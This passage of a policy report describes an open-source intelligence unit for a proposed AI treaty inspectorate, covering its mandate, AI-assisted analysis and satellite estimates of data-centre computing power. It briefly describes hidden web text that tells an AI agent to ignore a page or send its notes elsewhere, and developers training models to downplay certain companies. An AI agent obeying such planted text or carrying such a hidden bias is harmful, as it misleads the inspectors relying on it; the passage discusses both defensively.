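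Much of what angered delegations in 2012 had been available to them for years in long technical reports. Mayhew observes that many missions in Vienna are small, that one diplomat may cover many subjects, and that newcomers often have no background in the field. An AI inspectorate would have a similar audience, which is a good reason to put the rules in a short founding text.

### A draft mandate

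The following clauses are meant to answer the objections that the IAEA faced. No AI agreement contains clauses like these, and their time limits are only examples.

1. Open-source information is information that any member of the public can lawfully obtain, free or for payment. No party shall restrict access to information in order to keep it from the inspectorate.
2. The unit shall not use a false identity, get past a password or other barrier, or reward anyone for disclosing information that is not public. It shall not buy from others what it may not collect itself.
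3. A separate office shall receive intelligence from governments. The unit shall record what prompted each of its searches.
4. The unit shall review every party at least once a year, using the same published method.
5. The unit shall keep personal data and trade secrets only if it needs them to identify a site, chips or an activity that this agreement covers. It shall delete them once it has settled the question.
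6. Before the inspectorate reports a finding against a party to the other parties, it shall show that party the evidence and allow 30 days for a reply. This shall not delay an inspection.
7. The head of the unit may open a search. Any party may suggest a search, but none may order or stop one.
8. The unit shall sign its own assessments. Inspectors may dispute them but not alter them.

"Lawfully" is the hardest word in the definition because a government can change its laws. If it made land records secret the week after signing, a unit bound by local law would have to stop reading them. The second sentence of the definition addresses this, but a government could claim another reason for the change, and the inspectorate would struggle to disprove it.

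The ban on false identities also needs a limit, so that analysts can browse through an ordinary commercial connection. If an analyst visits the same company's website every day from the inspectorate's network, the company learns what the inspectorate suspects. A commercial connection hides the analyst's interest without deceiving anyone about who is asking. The ban should still cover posing as a recruiter to question an engineer, because that is deception, and a single exposed case could discredit the unit in every country it covers. Open-source analysts have no settled professional rules. Puccioni and Ashdown describe a 2019 workshop at which practitioners were still debating whether they could write any. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, has since proposed a code for verification bodies and non-governmental groups.

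Separating the unit from intelligence is difficult because public sources are one of the best ways to check a government's tip. The intelligence office could ask the unit to examine an address without saying who supplied it or what they alleged. The analysts would look with fewer preconceptions, and they would log that the search began with a tip. Without that entry, a government could pass its suspicions to the unit and later present the result as an independent discovery, which is close to what Berdennikov feared.

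Equal coverage would still require more hours on a country with a million AI chips than on one with a few hundred. Effort can also be far out of proportion to size, as the IAEA's figures for 2014 show. The 53 countries with individual approaches held 75 per cent of all safeguarded nuclear material and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55, which had no Additional Protocol, held 2 per cent and accounted for more than a fifth. A published method would let members see the reason for such differences. Countries whose companies and officials publish a lot would still, unfairly, generate more apparent discrepancies than secretive ones, so the inspectorate would have to avoid treating the number of discrepancies as a measure of guilt.

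The unit will sometimes need names and job titles, for instance when a chip engineer's published papers list an unfamiliar laboratory, but it will almost never need details of the engineer's family, health or politics. The IAEA lets staff see safeguards information only if their duties require it, and keeps it on a network separate from the rest of the agency's. An AI unit would need similar protection, since a collection of public facts about a company's sites can be more sensitive than any single fact in it.

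The right to reply should be easier for an open-source unit to honour than for the IAEA as a whole, since the unit can hand over a copy of a company filing without exposing a spy. A practical model for the reply is the explanatory note in which Iran set out its objections to the Director General's report in September 2026, and which the IAEA circulated, as Najafi (2026) told the Board in his *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*. The 30-day period cannot apply to leads, however, because a state could empty a suspect building in much less time.

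Governments will probably fight hardest over who may order a search. Berdennikov wanted the Board to decide what happens when a state fails to explain signs of undeclared work. That is reasonable for an inspection, which sends foreigners into a state's buildings. But if a council also had to approve searches of public records, a suspected state with a veto could block an inquiry before it began. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the United States and China would both have such a veto over challenge inspections. The council could instead approve the unit's annual plan and see its log of searches, which would expose an analyst with a grudge without giving any member control of a particular search.

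Analysts also need some distance from the inspectors. At the IAEA, a team led by an officer from one of the inspection divisions evaluates each state, and then a division director, a departmental committee and a separate quality-control section review the result. Working this closely with inspectors helps analysts learn what inspectors need, but it may also put pressure on them, because a team that has already decided to visit a site will want a file that justifies the trip. Signed assessments leave a record of what the analysts thought before the visit, and inspectors can later tell them whether they were right.

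### Two hard cases

In the first case, someone posts a cloud company's leaked internal spreadsheet on a public forum. It lists 12,000 AI chips at an address that appears in no declaration. The company demands its removal, but thousands of people already have copies.

The IAEA has had a document leaked like this. Its 2014 document on the State-level concept was marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". Three weeks after the document's date, the blog Arms Control Law posted it as *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), explaining that a friend had sent it. If a unit had to ignore such material, its analysts might be the only specialists in the field who had not read it.

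Using the spreadsheet freely would be worse, though. It might be a forgery. Puccioni and Ashdown recall the investigative group Bellingcat's finding that Russia's defence ministry presented altered satellite images to blame Ukraine for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. An intelligence service could also steal a genuine file and post it anonymously, passing secret information to the unit disguised as public information.

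The unit should therefore treat the spreadsheet only as a lead, and only if its staff had no part in the leak and can read the file without getting past a barrier. They should not republish it. A lease, a planning notice and a satellite image that fit the address can then support a finding, but the log must still show that the leak came first, so that the state can argue that someone planted the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet alone should not support an accusation, though it may be enough for a polite question to the state.

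In the second case, a data broker offers to sell profiles copied from millions of accounts on a professional networking site. The profiles might show forty data-centre technicians moving to a town with no declared data centre. Anyone with the money can buy the file, so it seems to be open-source information.

The unit should refuse to buy the file. The broker may have used fake accounts to copy the profiles, in which case the unit would be paying for deception that its own staff are forbidden to commit. The people in the file did not agree to the sale, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the agreement. Buying the file would also give the broker a reason to collect more, whereas reading a leaked file rewards nobody. The unit could buy counts of technicians by town, without names, if the seller can show that it collected the data lawfully. It could also read job advertisements, which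 employers intend the public to see.

If the unit refuses to buy the named data, it will miss leads that exist only there. National agencies will probably buy the data anyway and bring the results to the inspectorate. Those results would arrive through the intelligence office, so nobody could mistake them for the unit's own work.

### Broad or narrow?

The main argument for a narrow mandate is that states are more likely to consent to it. A unit that only checks declarations and prepares inspections works on matters that states have already agreed to discuss. Its questions are specific, and a state can answer them with a document or a visit. National intelligence agencies are far better equipped to look for hidden sites. During the dispute over the State-level concept, the IAEA secretariat's most useful assurance was that it was claiming no new rights. An AI inspectorate needs the United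 States and China to tolerate it, so it might last longer if it asked for little.

An inspectorate most needs the analysts to find what a state has not declared, however, and a narrow mandate would exclude that work. Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors who concentrated on what it had declared, and a careful violator of an AI agreement would also keep its chips at undeclared sites. The IAEA wrote in 2014 that evaluating all its information had led it, "in a number of cases", to detect material and activities that states should have declared. It did not name the cases or say how much public sources contributed, so its statement is modest support for a broad mandate, though stronger than the public record of individual cases provides.

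Russia's complaint also supports a broad mandate in one respect. A member that fears the United States or China will manipulate the evidence should want the inspectorate to have its own researchers, because otherwise every lead about an undeclared site will come from a government or an informant.

On balance, the founders should let the unit search widely but restrict how it collects information and whom it tells. From its first day, it should be able to look for undeclared sites and warn about growing capabilities, while the inspectorate's leadership decides what to publish. Some governments would still object, since Berdennikov's list of unreliable sources included the media. If either the United States or China refused to allow searches, the founders could start the unit with work on declarations and inspections and set a date to reconsider the rest of the mandate. They should not expect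 to widen it quickly, because the IAEA's members took six years to approve the Model Additional Protocol even after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

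## How would the unit turn public material into findings, and with what tools?

A unit allowed to search widely will collect far more than its staff can read. The IAEA has faced this problem since the mid-1990s, when it began storing public material in its own database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS). At first analysts searched the web by hand, printed pages to PDF and ran scripts to load the files. In 2016 the agency set out to automate these chores, and it launched a new version of OSIS early in 2018 (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, *OSIS 2.0*, 2018). The new version left analysts to decide whether an item is relevant, where it belongs and who should receive it.

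### One article's path through OSIS

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that an engineering firm will build "hot cells" at a research institute. Hot cells are shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material remotely. A state can use them to separate plutonium from spent fuel or to make medical isotopes.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how OSIS would handle such an article. The system searches the web for keywords staff have chosen and adds new items twice a day. It collects news, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers, blogs, social media posts, photographs, video and audio. Software tags each item by country, facility, publisher or author, and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. The hot-cell article would probably be tagged as reprocessing, the separation of plutonium and uranium from spent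 fuel. A machine-learning model also predicts how relevant the article is to safeguards.

Each analyst covers a set of countries. The analyst for this country opens the article, confirms or discards it, and corrects the tags. If the institute makes medical isotopes, the analyst might change the fuel-cycle tag but keep the article, because the rooms could later serve another purpose. According to Krawec, this routine work takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. The article may then go into the daily newsletter and the State file. At the yearly review, evaluators can compare the article with what the state declared about the institute.

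Keywords are the weak point, because a search for "hot cell" would have missed the article if the newspaper had written "shielded laboratory". *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes two improvements that the IAEA has tried. They are the relevance prediction and software that sorts documents according to the agency's "physical model", a technical description of the steps in the fuel cycle. The agency also wants to measure how similar documents are, which could reveal that research groups in two countries are working on the same problem.

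The physical model helps people as well as software. In its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013*, the IAEA planned to derive search terms from the model. Analysts are less likely to forget a step if they start from the steps of a process than if they list whatever words come to mind.

### A version for AI

Krawec assesses 24 IAEA verification tools and considers an "OSIS for AI" one of the easiest equivalents to build, because it would need no consent from states or companies. Independent researchers could run it as a public database of model releases, research papers, company disclosures, patents, social media posts and shipping records for computing hardware. They could tag entries by details such as country, company, AI model and hardware. Krawec accepts that the database's coverage would be incomplete.

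Such a database would be useful even before any treaty existed. An inspectorate couldn't make its own collection fully public, because the choice of items and tags would show what its analysts suspected, and many publishers would object to free copies of their articles. But the unit could import a public database that others maintained, which would reveal very little.

Krawec's proposed tags are suited to tracking known companies and models. An undeclared site may have no known owner or announced model, so the unit would need additional tags.

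| Tag | What it records | Why the unit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | District, address or coordinates | It connects items about one location even if they name different companies |
| Site | The unit's own number for a building | Buildings change names and owners |
| Organisation and role | Owner, tenant, builder, chip seller or power supplier | A builder may publish what the owner keeps quiet |
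| Hardware | Chip type, quantity, server model or cooling equipment | It supports estimates of computing power |
| AI model | Name, version and reported amount of training | It raises the question of where the developer trained the model |
| Dates | When the event happened, when the source reported it and when the unit collected it | Old news often reappears as new |
| Origin | First-hand, copied, leaked or machine-translated | Ten copies of one report are still one report |
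| Reason for search | Routine collection, an earlier lead or a request from the intelligence office | The mandate requires a log |

The tags do not record whether the state has declared the site. Declarations are confidential, so that information belongs only on a separate network.

The unit would also need an equivalent of the physical model. The following topic tree covers the steps from making a chip to using a finished AI model:

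- Chips: design, manufacture, memory and packaging, server assembly, sale, resale and smuggling
- Buildings: land, planning permission, electricity, cooling, construction and network cables
- Organisations: ownership, finance, public tenders and rental of computing power
- Development work: job advertisements, research groups, training methods and data
- Models: releases, test results, and commercial or military use
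- Rules: subsidies, export controls and new secrecy laws

Each topic would have its own search terms in every language the unit covers. Under "cooling", analysts would list the words that pipe fitters and pump suppliers use, since a contractor may never mention AI. An item could belong under several topics. The tree would also help analysts notice gaps. If a company releases a large model and the unit has no information about a cluster where the company could have trained it, someone should look for one, though the company may have rented the chips from a declared site.

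### The tools at work

Suppose a trade magazine reports that a contractor has installed liquid cooling for a logistics company in a former aluminium smelter. Warehouses rarely need liquid cooling, and smelters have very large electricity connections. The unit would use several tools to follow up this lead.

| Tool | What it would do with the lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Save the article with its date and a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes | It proves what the magazine printed, not that the report was true |
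| Company matching | Connect the logistics company to others through directors, addresses and registration numbers | Common names produce false connections |
| Trade database | List imports of servers by the company and its suppliers | Customs categories often combine AI servers with other computers |
| Patent and paper databases | Show whether a connected company has developed cooling for AI chips | Patent applications usually appear about 18 months after filing |
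| Translation | Let analysts read local reports about the smelter | A fluent translation can contain a wrong name or quantity |
| Search | Find older items about the site, including ones that use different words | Analysts may not notice what it has missed |
| Separate network | Compare the address with the state's declaration | Staff cannot use online services there |

*Automated Processing of Open Source Information for Nonproliferation Purposes*, by Stewart, Lee and ElGebaly, arranges such tools into workflows that run from collection and storage through enrichment to visualisation. Enrichment adds information to the raw text. In the smelter story, the software might find that the logistics company shares a director and a postal address with a subsidiary of a cloud company. It would store this in a knowledge graph, a network in which people, companies and places are points and the relationships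 between them are lines. Every line should record its source, so that an analyst can remove the line if the shared director turns out to be two people with the same name.

Place names cause similar trouble. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, another American government laboratory, tested how well language models could find locations in public text. Their paper, *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, lists ambiguous names, vague descriptions and misinformation among the difficulties. The researchers concluded that the models could speed up the work considerably, but that staff must systematically check the results against authoritative maps and other geographic data.

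The IAEA's experience suggests buying some tools and building others. Its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022) mentions a commercial reference manager for scientific papers and a trade-analysis tool, The Big Table, which the agency developed with the European Union's Joint Research Centre. The agency also asks donors for access to paid databases and calls this support essential. The plan includes the possible recovery of old data from obsolete computer systems. An AI unit could avoid that problem by storing its archive in common file formats from the start, with a second copy in another city.

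Analysts could move public material onto the separate network, which like the IAEA's would have no connection to the internet, but they must not move confidential material off it. If they looked up the smelter in the declaration, found nothing and then ran fifty web searches about it, the searches could reveal that it was missing. They should therefore finish the public research on a promising lead before anyone checks the declaration. This order also keeps them from reading the evidence differently because they already know that the site is missing.

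### What AI can do for the analysts

In January 2026 the IAEA announced two large projects for its safeguards department. SGAi is meant to identify tasks for AI, introduce it and set rules for its use. SGLake would bring data from many sources together on one secure platform and improve how the department manages it. The projects complement each other because software can't compare a trade record with a declaration if they are stored in incompatible systems. The agency also wants better document scanning, translation that works inside its disconnected network, and staff who know more about AI.

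Older plans suggest that getting a tool into daily use may take a while. In 2012 the agency intended to have a system for monitoring scientific literature, searchable by meaning as well as keyword, in place by July 2013. The plan for 2022–2023 still included work on language software to find and classify scientific publications. Later methods were no doubt better, but an AI inspectorate should not assume that a tool will be in daily use soon after a successful trial.

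According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that AI helps to filter and order sources, while inspectors draw the conclusions. He rejected the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2025), a report on a January 2025 meeting with 30 outside experts, also concludes that AI cannot replace analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions.

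Some of the workshop's other statements are out of date, including the report's claim that AI "does not reason", which is no longer a useful description of the best models. As of late 2026, AI agents can carry out long series of steps using search engines and other software. An agent could do much of the early research on the smelter by collecting local news in several languages, tracing the companies and drafting a note with references. The case for keeping people in charge now depends less on the models' limits than on the need for someone to answer for mistakes. An accused government will want to question a person who can explain the evidence.

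An agent's accuracy is harder to establish, because no public test appears to have measured it across the whole job, from the first search to a reviewed finding about a treaty. The clearest recent figure from safeguards concerns video. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards*, a new tool can reduce the events that inspectors need to examine closely from 700 in six months to 11, a cut of 98 per cent. This figure measures saved work rather than accuracy, since it would be the same if one of the other 689 events had been important.

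The unit would have to measure how many important items its own filter misses and how many unimportant ones it lets through. Suppose the unit collects 20,000 items a day, of which 50 matter. If the filter passes 90 per cent of the important items and 1 per cent of the rest (invented figures), it discards five important items a day and sends analysts the other 45, along with about 200 unimportant ones. At a minute each, the analysts can read everything they receive in about four hours of combined work.

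Spot checks would hardly ever find those five. Someone who read 200 randomly chosen discards a day would find an important one about once every twenty days. It would be more efficient to add 100 older items of known importance to the stream and count how many the filter keeps. Some of these should use unusual words, or the test will only confirm that the filter recognises the obvious cases.

Translation and source checking need tests of their own. Bilingual analysts could mark 200 translated passages, counting mistranslated names, numbers and negations separately from clumsy style. To test source checking, staff could give an agent 100 claims with references, half of which don't support the claim, and count how many unsupported claims it catches and how many supported ones it wrongly rejects. They would have to repeat both tests whenever the model changed. The IAEA seems to consider oversight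 of AI tools unresolved, since the programme for its *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026) listed it as a topic.

### Invented facts and planted documents

A language model can produce a confident statement about a contract that never existed. The workshop report calls such errors "currently an inevitable feature of generative AI". Parada and colleagues recommend a partial remedy called retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the unit's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and adds these passages to the model's instructions. The model can then base its answer on them and cite them. Staff can add or remove a document without retraining the model.

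The model may still misread a passage, or the search may fail to find the right one. Analysts should open every source an answer cites before relying on the answer. They should take "no evidence found" to mean only that the search found none, because the collection may contain the evidence under another name.

Planted documents are more dangerous in one respect, because the citation leads to a real page. Parada and colleagues warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to incriminate another state or to hide their own activities. Altered images are not new. Parada and colleagues give the example of a Swedish agency that covered a government organisation's headquarters with trees and fields in aerial photographs. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, extends the warning to scientific literature.

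With generative AI, one person could quickly create a fake local news site, a fake cooling contractor and a year of plausible posts about the smelter. A rival might do this to provoke a useless inspection. A violator might instead invent fifty suspicious buildings so that the unit would waste time on them and overlook the real one. The decoys could work quite well because the draft superintelligence treaty strictly limits challenge inspections.

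The defences are mostly ordinary checks. Analysts can check when the news site first appeared, whether the contractor filed accounts before the story broke, and whether older images show a building at the address. Records that predate the dispute are much harder to fake convincingly than new ones. Parada and colleagues quote the memoirs of the former IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei, who wrote of "google searches and common sense" as a way to check information from third parties.

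AI agents add another weakness, because a web page can contain hidden text that instructs an agent to ignore the page or send its notes elsewhere. The workshop report warns of unauthorised access, manipulated data and unintended behaviour, and calls for strong safeguards. At a minimum, an agent that reads the open web should not be able to access declarations or delete anything from the archive.

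Even honest websites can reveal the unit's work, because search engines, company registers and database sellers can record what a customer looks up. The ordinary commercial connection that the mandate allows would hide the inspectorate's name, but an unusual series of searches about one smelter might still attract attention. The best protection is to download or buy whole registers and search the copies in-house, although this costs more and the copies are always slightly out of date. For a few sensitive leads, analysts may have to forgo further searches because the risk is too high.

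### Whose models?

The same risk applies to AI models. Unless the unit limited itself to weaker models, it would also have to depend on one of the two main inspected parties. The strongest models come from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which an AI inspectorate would almost certainly have to inspect. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are Chinese.

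| | Hosted American model | Chinese open-weight model on the unit's computers | Small model that the unit trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The strongest | Strong, but below the best hosted models | Good at one narrow task |
| Who could see the questions | The company | Only the unit, if its computers are secure | Only the unit, if its computers are secure |
| Who controls changes | The company, which can alter or withdraw the model | The unit, which can keep one version | The unit |
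| Possible bias | The company could favour itself or its country | The developer could have done the same before release | Mistakes in the unit's own training examples |
| Use on the separate network | No | Yes | Yes |

A hosted model runs on the company's computers, so every question leaves the unit. If analysts asked such a model whether the smelter's tenant had links to the model's developer, they would reveal the investigation to the developer. A contract could forbid the company to store or read the questions. But the unit's reputation would depend on other members believing that the company had complied, which they would struggle to verify.

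An open-weight model solves the privacy problem, but its developer could still have trained it to play down reports about certain companies. Specialists cannot reliably detect such training by inspecting the model's parameters. The unit can at least test a fixed copy as often as it likes. Staff could take 500 documents about American and Chinese companies, swap the names and nationalities, and see whether the relevance scores change. They should run the same test on American models. Tests like this would not catch a bias that appears only in rare circumstances, such as when a document mentions one particular building.

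The unit should use small models for more of its work than their modest abilities suggest. The IAEA workshop recommended considering them for finding and classifying text, because they are more transparent than large ones and sometimes perform better on a specific task. Ranking articles by relevance is such a task, and the unit's analysts would produce new training examples every day by confirming or discarding items.

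The unit could sensibly rank material with its own small models and use an open-weight model for translation and questions, including on the separate network. It could send hosted models large jobs on public material that reveal no particular interest, such as summarising every electricity connection notice that a country published last year. For important documents, it could run both an American and a Chinese model and give any disagreement to an analyst. Agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because both models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

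The unit should also be careful about what it offers suppliers in return. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA* reports that the IAEA has agreed to let Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, use its data to refine AI models. The data is unclassified and includes the agency's publications, which the partnership could make easier to search. If an AI inspectorate made the same arrangement with a leading AI developer, it would help improve the product of a company it had to inspect.

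### Before a finding leaves the unit

The unit can share a lead internally based on one article, as long as everyone can see how little evidence supports it. A finding goes to the evaluators and perhaps to a government, so it needs a formal review. Four rules would address most of what can go wrong.

The unit should require at least two independent sources for a finding, and count sources by where the information began. Six websites repeating the contractor's press release about the smelter count as one source. A notice from the grid operator about a new connection would be a second, because the contractor did not write it. At least one source should be hard for either the suspected party or its accuser to fabricate. One good source is enough for a question to the state, as with the leaked spreadsheet.

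The head of the unit should then assign a challenger who has not worked on the case to write the best innocent explanation and name evidence that could distinguish it from the suspicion. For the smelter, the obvious innocent explanation is cryptocurrency mining, which also needs cheap electricity and a lot of cooling. Purchases of specialised mining machines would support that explanation, while purchases of the fast network equipment that connects AI chips would count against it. Parada and colleagues suggest that AI can provide an alternative assessment alongside the experts' own. The challenger could use a model for this, though preferably not the one that helped write the draft.

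The finding should give a numerical probability for each claim. Analysts might be 90 per cent sure that the smelter contains a data centre. If it does, they might think it 60 per cent likely that the chips exceed the limit for declaration. The chance that the site contains a cluster the state had to declare is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. A report that gave only the first figure would make the case sound much stronger than it was. The finding should also state which steps relied on AI and who checked them.

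The unit should keep a record of its errors and show it to the inspectorate's leadership every year. If analysts give 20 findings a confidence of 70 per cent, about 14 should prove correct, but with so few cases chance could easily produce anything from 10 to 18. The unit would learn faster if it also scored smaller predictions that it can check soon, such as who owns a company or when a building will open. When a finding proves wrong, the unit should send a correction to everyone who received it.

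The record must include what the unit missed. If inspectors or a government discover an undeclared site, analysts should search the archive for signs available beforehand, much as the IAEA's workshop in 2000 did for Iraq. They may find that the filter discarded the crucial article, that an analyst read it and saw nothing unusual, or that no public source mentioned the site. In the first two cases, the unit could correct the filter or retrain the analyst. In the third, the inspectorate would need to look for such sites by other means.

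## What can satellite images tell the unit about data centres?

Satellite images let the unit check written sources without relying on what a state or company chooses to publish. A government that keeps a data centre out of newspapers and company filings still can't easily stop a satellite from photographing the building. The images are less useful on their own, because analysts need some idea of where to look and can't see what is inside.

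### How an analyst works

The search for a site often begins with a text. In *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities*, Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018) followed up a single Iranian news report about a nuclear waste store. They searched commercial satellite images around the town of Anarak and found the store and a new ore-processing plant near an old mine that contains uranium. Researchers find data centres in much the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps AI data centres, gives an example from Mississippi in its *Methodology*. Its staff read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, looked for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

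Once analysts have a location, they buy older images from suppliers' archives and order new ones. *Detection via Persistence*, by Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, describes a test of this approach in May 2018 on an industrial plant under construction. Over two weeks, the team requested 33 images from seven suppliers and received 26, on average just under two days after they were taken. The images differed in sharpness, light and viewing angle, so software had to correct and align them before anyone could compare dates without the risk of mistaking a longer shadow for a new wall.

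Software can mark the differences between images from two dates, but most of them won't matter. Haddal and colleagues could see thousands of changes, such as moved cars and equipment, in fewer than 50 images, and analysed only a fraction of them. An analyst has to pick out the important changes by considering an object's size, shape, shadow and surroundings. For example, a large building with lorry bays along its sides and no cooling equipment is probably a warehouse.

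The analyst also works out when a building appeared, which must be between the last image without it and the first image with it. Each identification in the written report needs a statement of confidence. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* recommends "suspect", "possible" and "probable", in rising order of confidence, and warns that readers will take a claim without such a word as certain. The numerical probabilities that the unit uses for its other findings would be clearer than these words.

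### Optical, radar and thermal images

Optical images are photographs taken in sunlight, and cloud can block them. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, enough to see cleared land and large buildings. Analysts need about 50 centimetres to identify most data-centre equipment, and 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's opportunities to photograph the same place. Analysts can follow construction with an image every week or two, but they need several a day to follow daily traffic.

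Radar satellites send out radio pulses, which pass through cloud, and record the echoes. Metal fences and roof edges stand out in their images. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalogue page from an image marketplace, lists thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and includes a sample of a data centre in Abilene, Texas. At that resolution an analyst can see which parts of a site are warm, but can't count the cooling fans.

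### The signs of a large data centre

According to Epoch AI, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Analysts can learn something different from each, and from the construction work that comes first.

| Sign | What it supports | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | When work began and how large the site might become | Many other projects start in the same way |
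| Foundations, steel frame and roof | How far construction has got, and sometimes how many rows of computers the builder plans | Work may pause for months |
| Substation | How much power the grid might deliver | It may serve a neighbour, and in China it is often inside a building |
| Backup generators | Roughly how much power the site needs, if a permit gives their size | Some of the largest AI sites have backup for only part of their load |
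| Cooling equipment | How much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can use | Some equipment is indoors, and different types can look alike |
| Moving fans, water vapour and parked cars | Whether the site is running | None of them shows what the computers are doing |

These signs can show that a company's public statements are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, said the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but an inspectorate could have asked the company to explain it.

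A case in Memphis, Tennessee, is closer to checking a declaration. The AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. By October, analysts could count 12 in a satellite image, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines the authorities had approved by then.

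Images can also show when a site starts operating, even in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was being cleared. An image from June 2025 shows coloured smears over some of the cooling fans on one finished building. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so moving blades appear with coloured edges, and Epoch AI concluded that the building was running. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof. Two months later its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

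### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, which the site has to remove. Analysts can therefore estimate how much power the computers can use from how much heat the cooling equipment can handle. Epoch AI has built a model for this from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts and measures the units and fans, and uses the model to estimate their capacity.

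The main alternative is to estimate power from the size of the building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates missing power figures with a machine-learning model whose inputs include floor area and climate. This can work well across many similar buildings but is risky for a single suspect site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at more than 100 kilowatts, against about 10 for an ordinary rack. Two halls of the same size could therefore need very different amounts of power, and their cooling equipment would be better evidence of the difference than their size.

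The cooling model also has a large margin of error. The equipment's real capacity could in theory be anywhere between half and double the estimate, depending on how operators run it. In practice, Epoch AI found that its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of other figures, such as those based on a known number of chips. It expects 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The error may be larger for unfamiliar sites, because Epoch AI used those other figures to adjust the model. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists gives the estimated range as 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure is 300.

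Misidentified equipment can also make the estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the site implies. Suppose the unit found an identical building that a state had not declared, and did not know whose chips were inside.

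1. **Power for computers.** The towers also remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so the computers' share is smaller than 210.5 megawatts. For a company like Google, Epoch AI assumes that the whole site needs 1.2 times as much power as its computers at peak, and that cooling capacity is somewhere between the two. Dividing by 1.1, the midpoint, gives 191 megawatts.
2. **Power for the site.** Multiplying by 1.2 gives about 230 megawatts.
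3. **Number of chips.** Each Blackwell chip needs at least 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the rack and other computing equipment. For Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips the figure is about 1.8 kilowatts, because Epoch AI expects a building at Horinger to run 76,000 of them on 135 megawatts.
4. **Computing power.** The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100. The same Horinger building would need 3.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that in 2028 Google's mix of chips there will need only 0.44.

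The low and high cases below divide and multiply the 191 megawatts by 1.4.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers (megawatts) | 137 | 191 | 268 |
| Power for the site (megawatts) | 164 | 230 | 321 |
| Number of chips, if Huawei Ascend 950 | 77,000 | 108,000 | 151,000 |
| Number of chips, if Nvidia Blackwell (at most) | 86,000 | 121,000 | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, if Huawei Ascend 950 | 37,000 | 52,000 | 73,000 |
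| H100-equivalents, if Google's 2028 mix | 313,000 | 438,000 | 613,000 |

The type of chip matters most to the estimate of computing power. A different chip can change that estimate by a factor of more than eight, whereas the error in the cooling estimate changes each result by a factor of about two between the low and high cases. The estimated number of chips varies much less with the type of chip, because these Huawei and Nvidia chips need broadly similar amounts of power. Power alone can therefore be a misleading guide to computing power. Epoch AI expects the power for the Omaha site's computers to grow from 237 to 395 megawatts by 2028, but the site's computing power to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

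Analysts can't see the chips, so they have to infer the type from sales records, company statements or the building's age and owner. Those inferences can be weak. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, which has 221 megawatts for computers. ByteDance "possibly" owns the chips. The estimate of 123,000 H100-equivalents assumes that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. If some were smuggled Nvidia chips, the true figure could be much higher.

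For an undeclared site, even the low estimate of 37,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to act on, because it is far above the draft superintelligence treaty's threshold of sixteen. Images are a much poorer check on the number of chips at a declared site. If a state declared 20,000 chips and installed 26,000, the extra 30 per cent would be within the error of the cooling estimate, so inspectors would have to count the chips.

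### Where images fail

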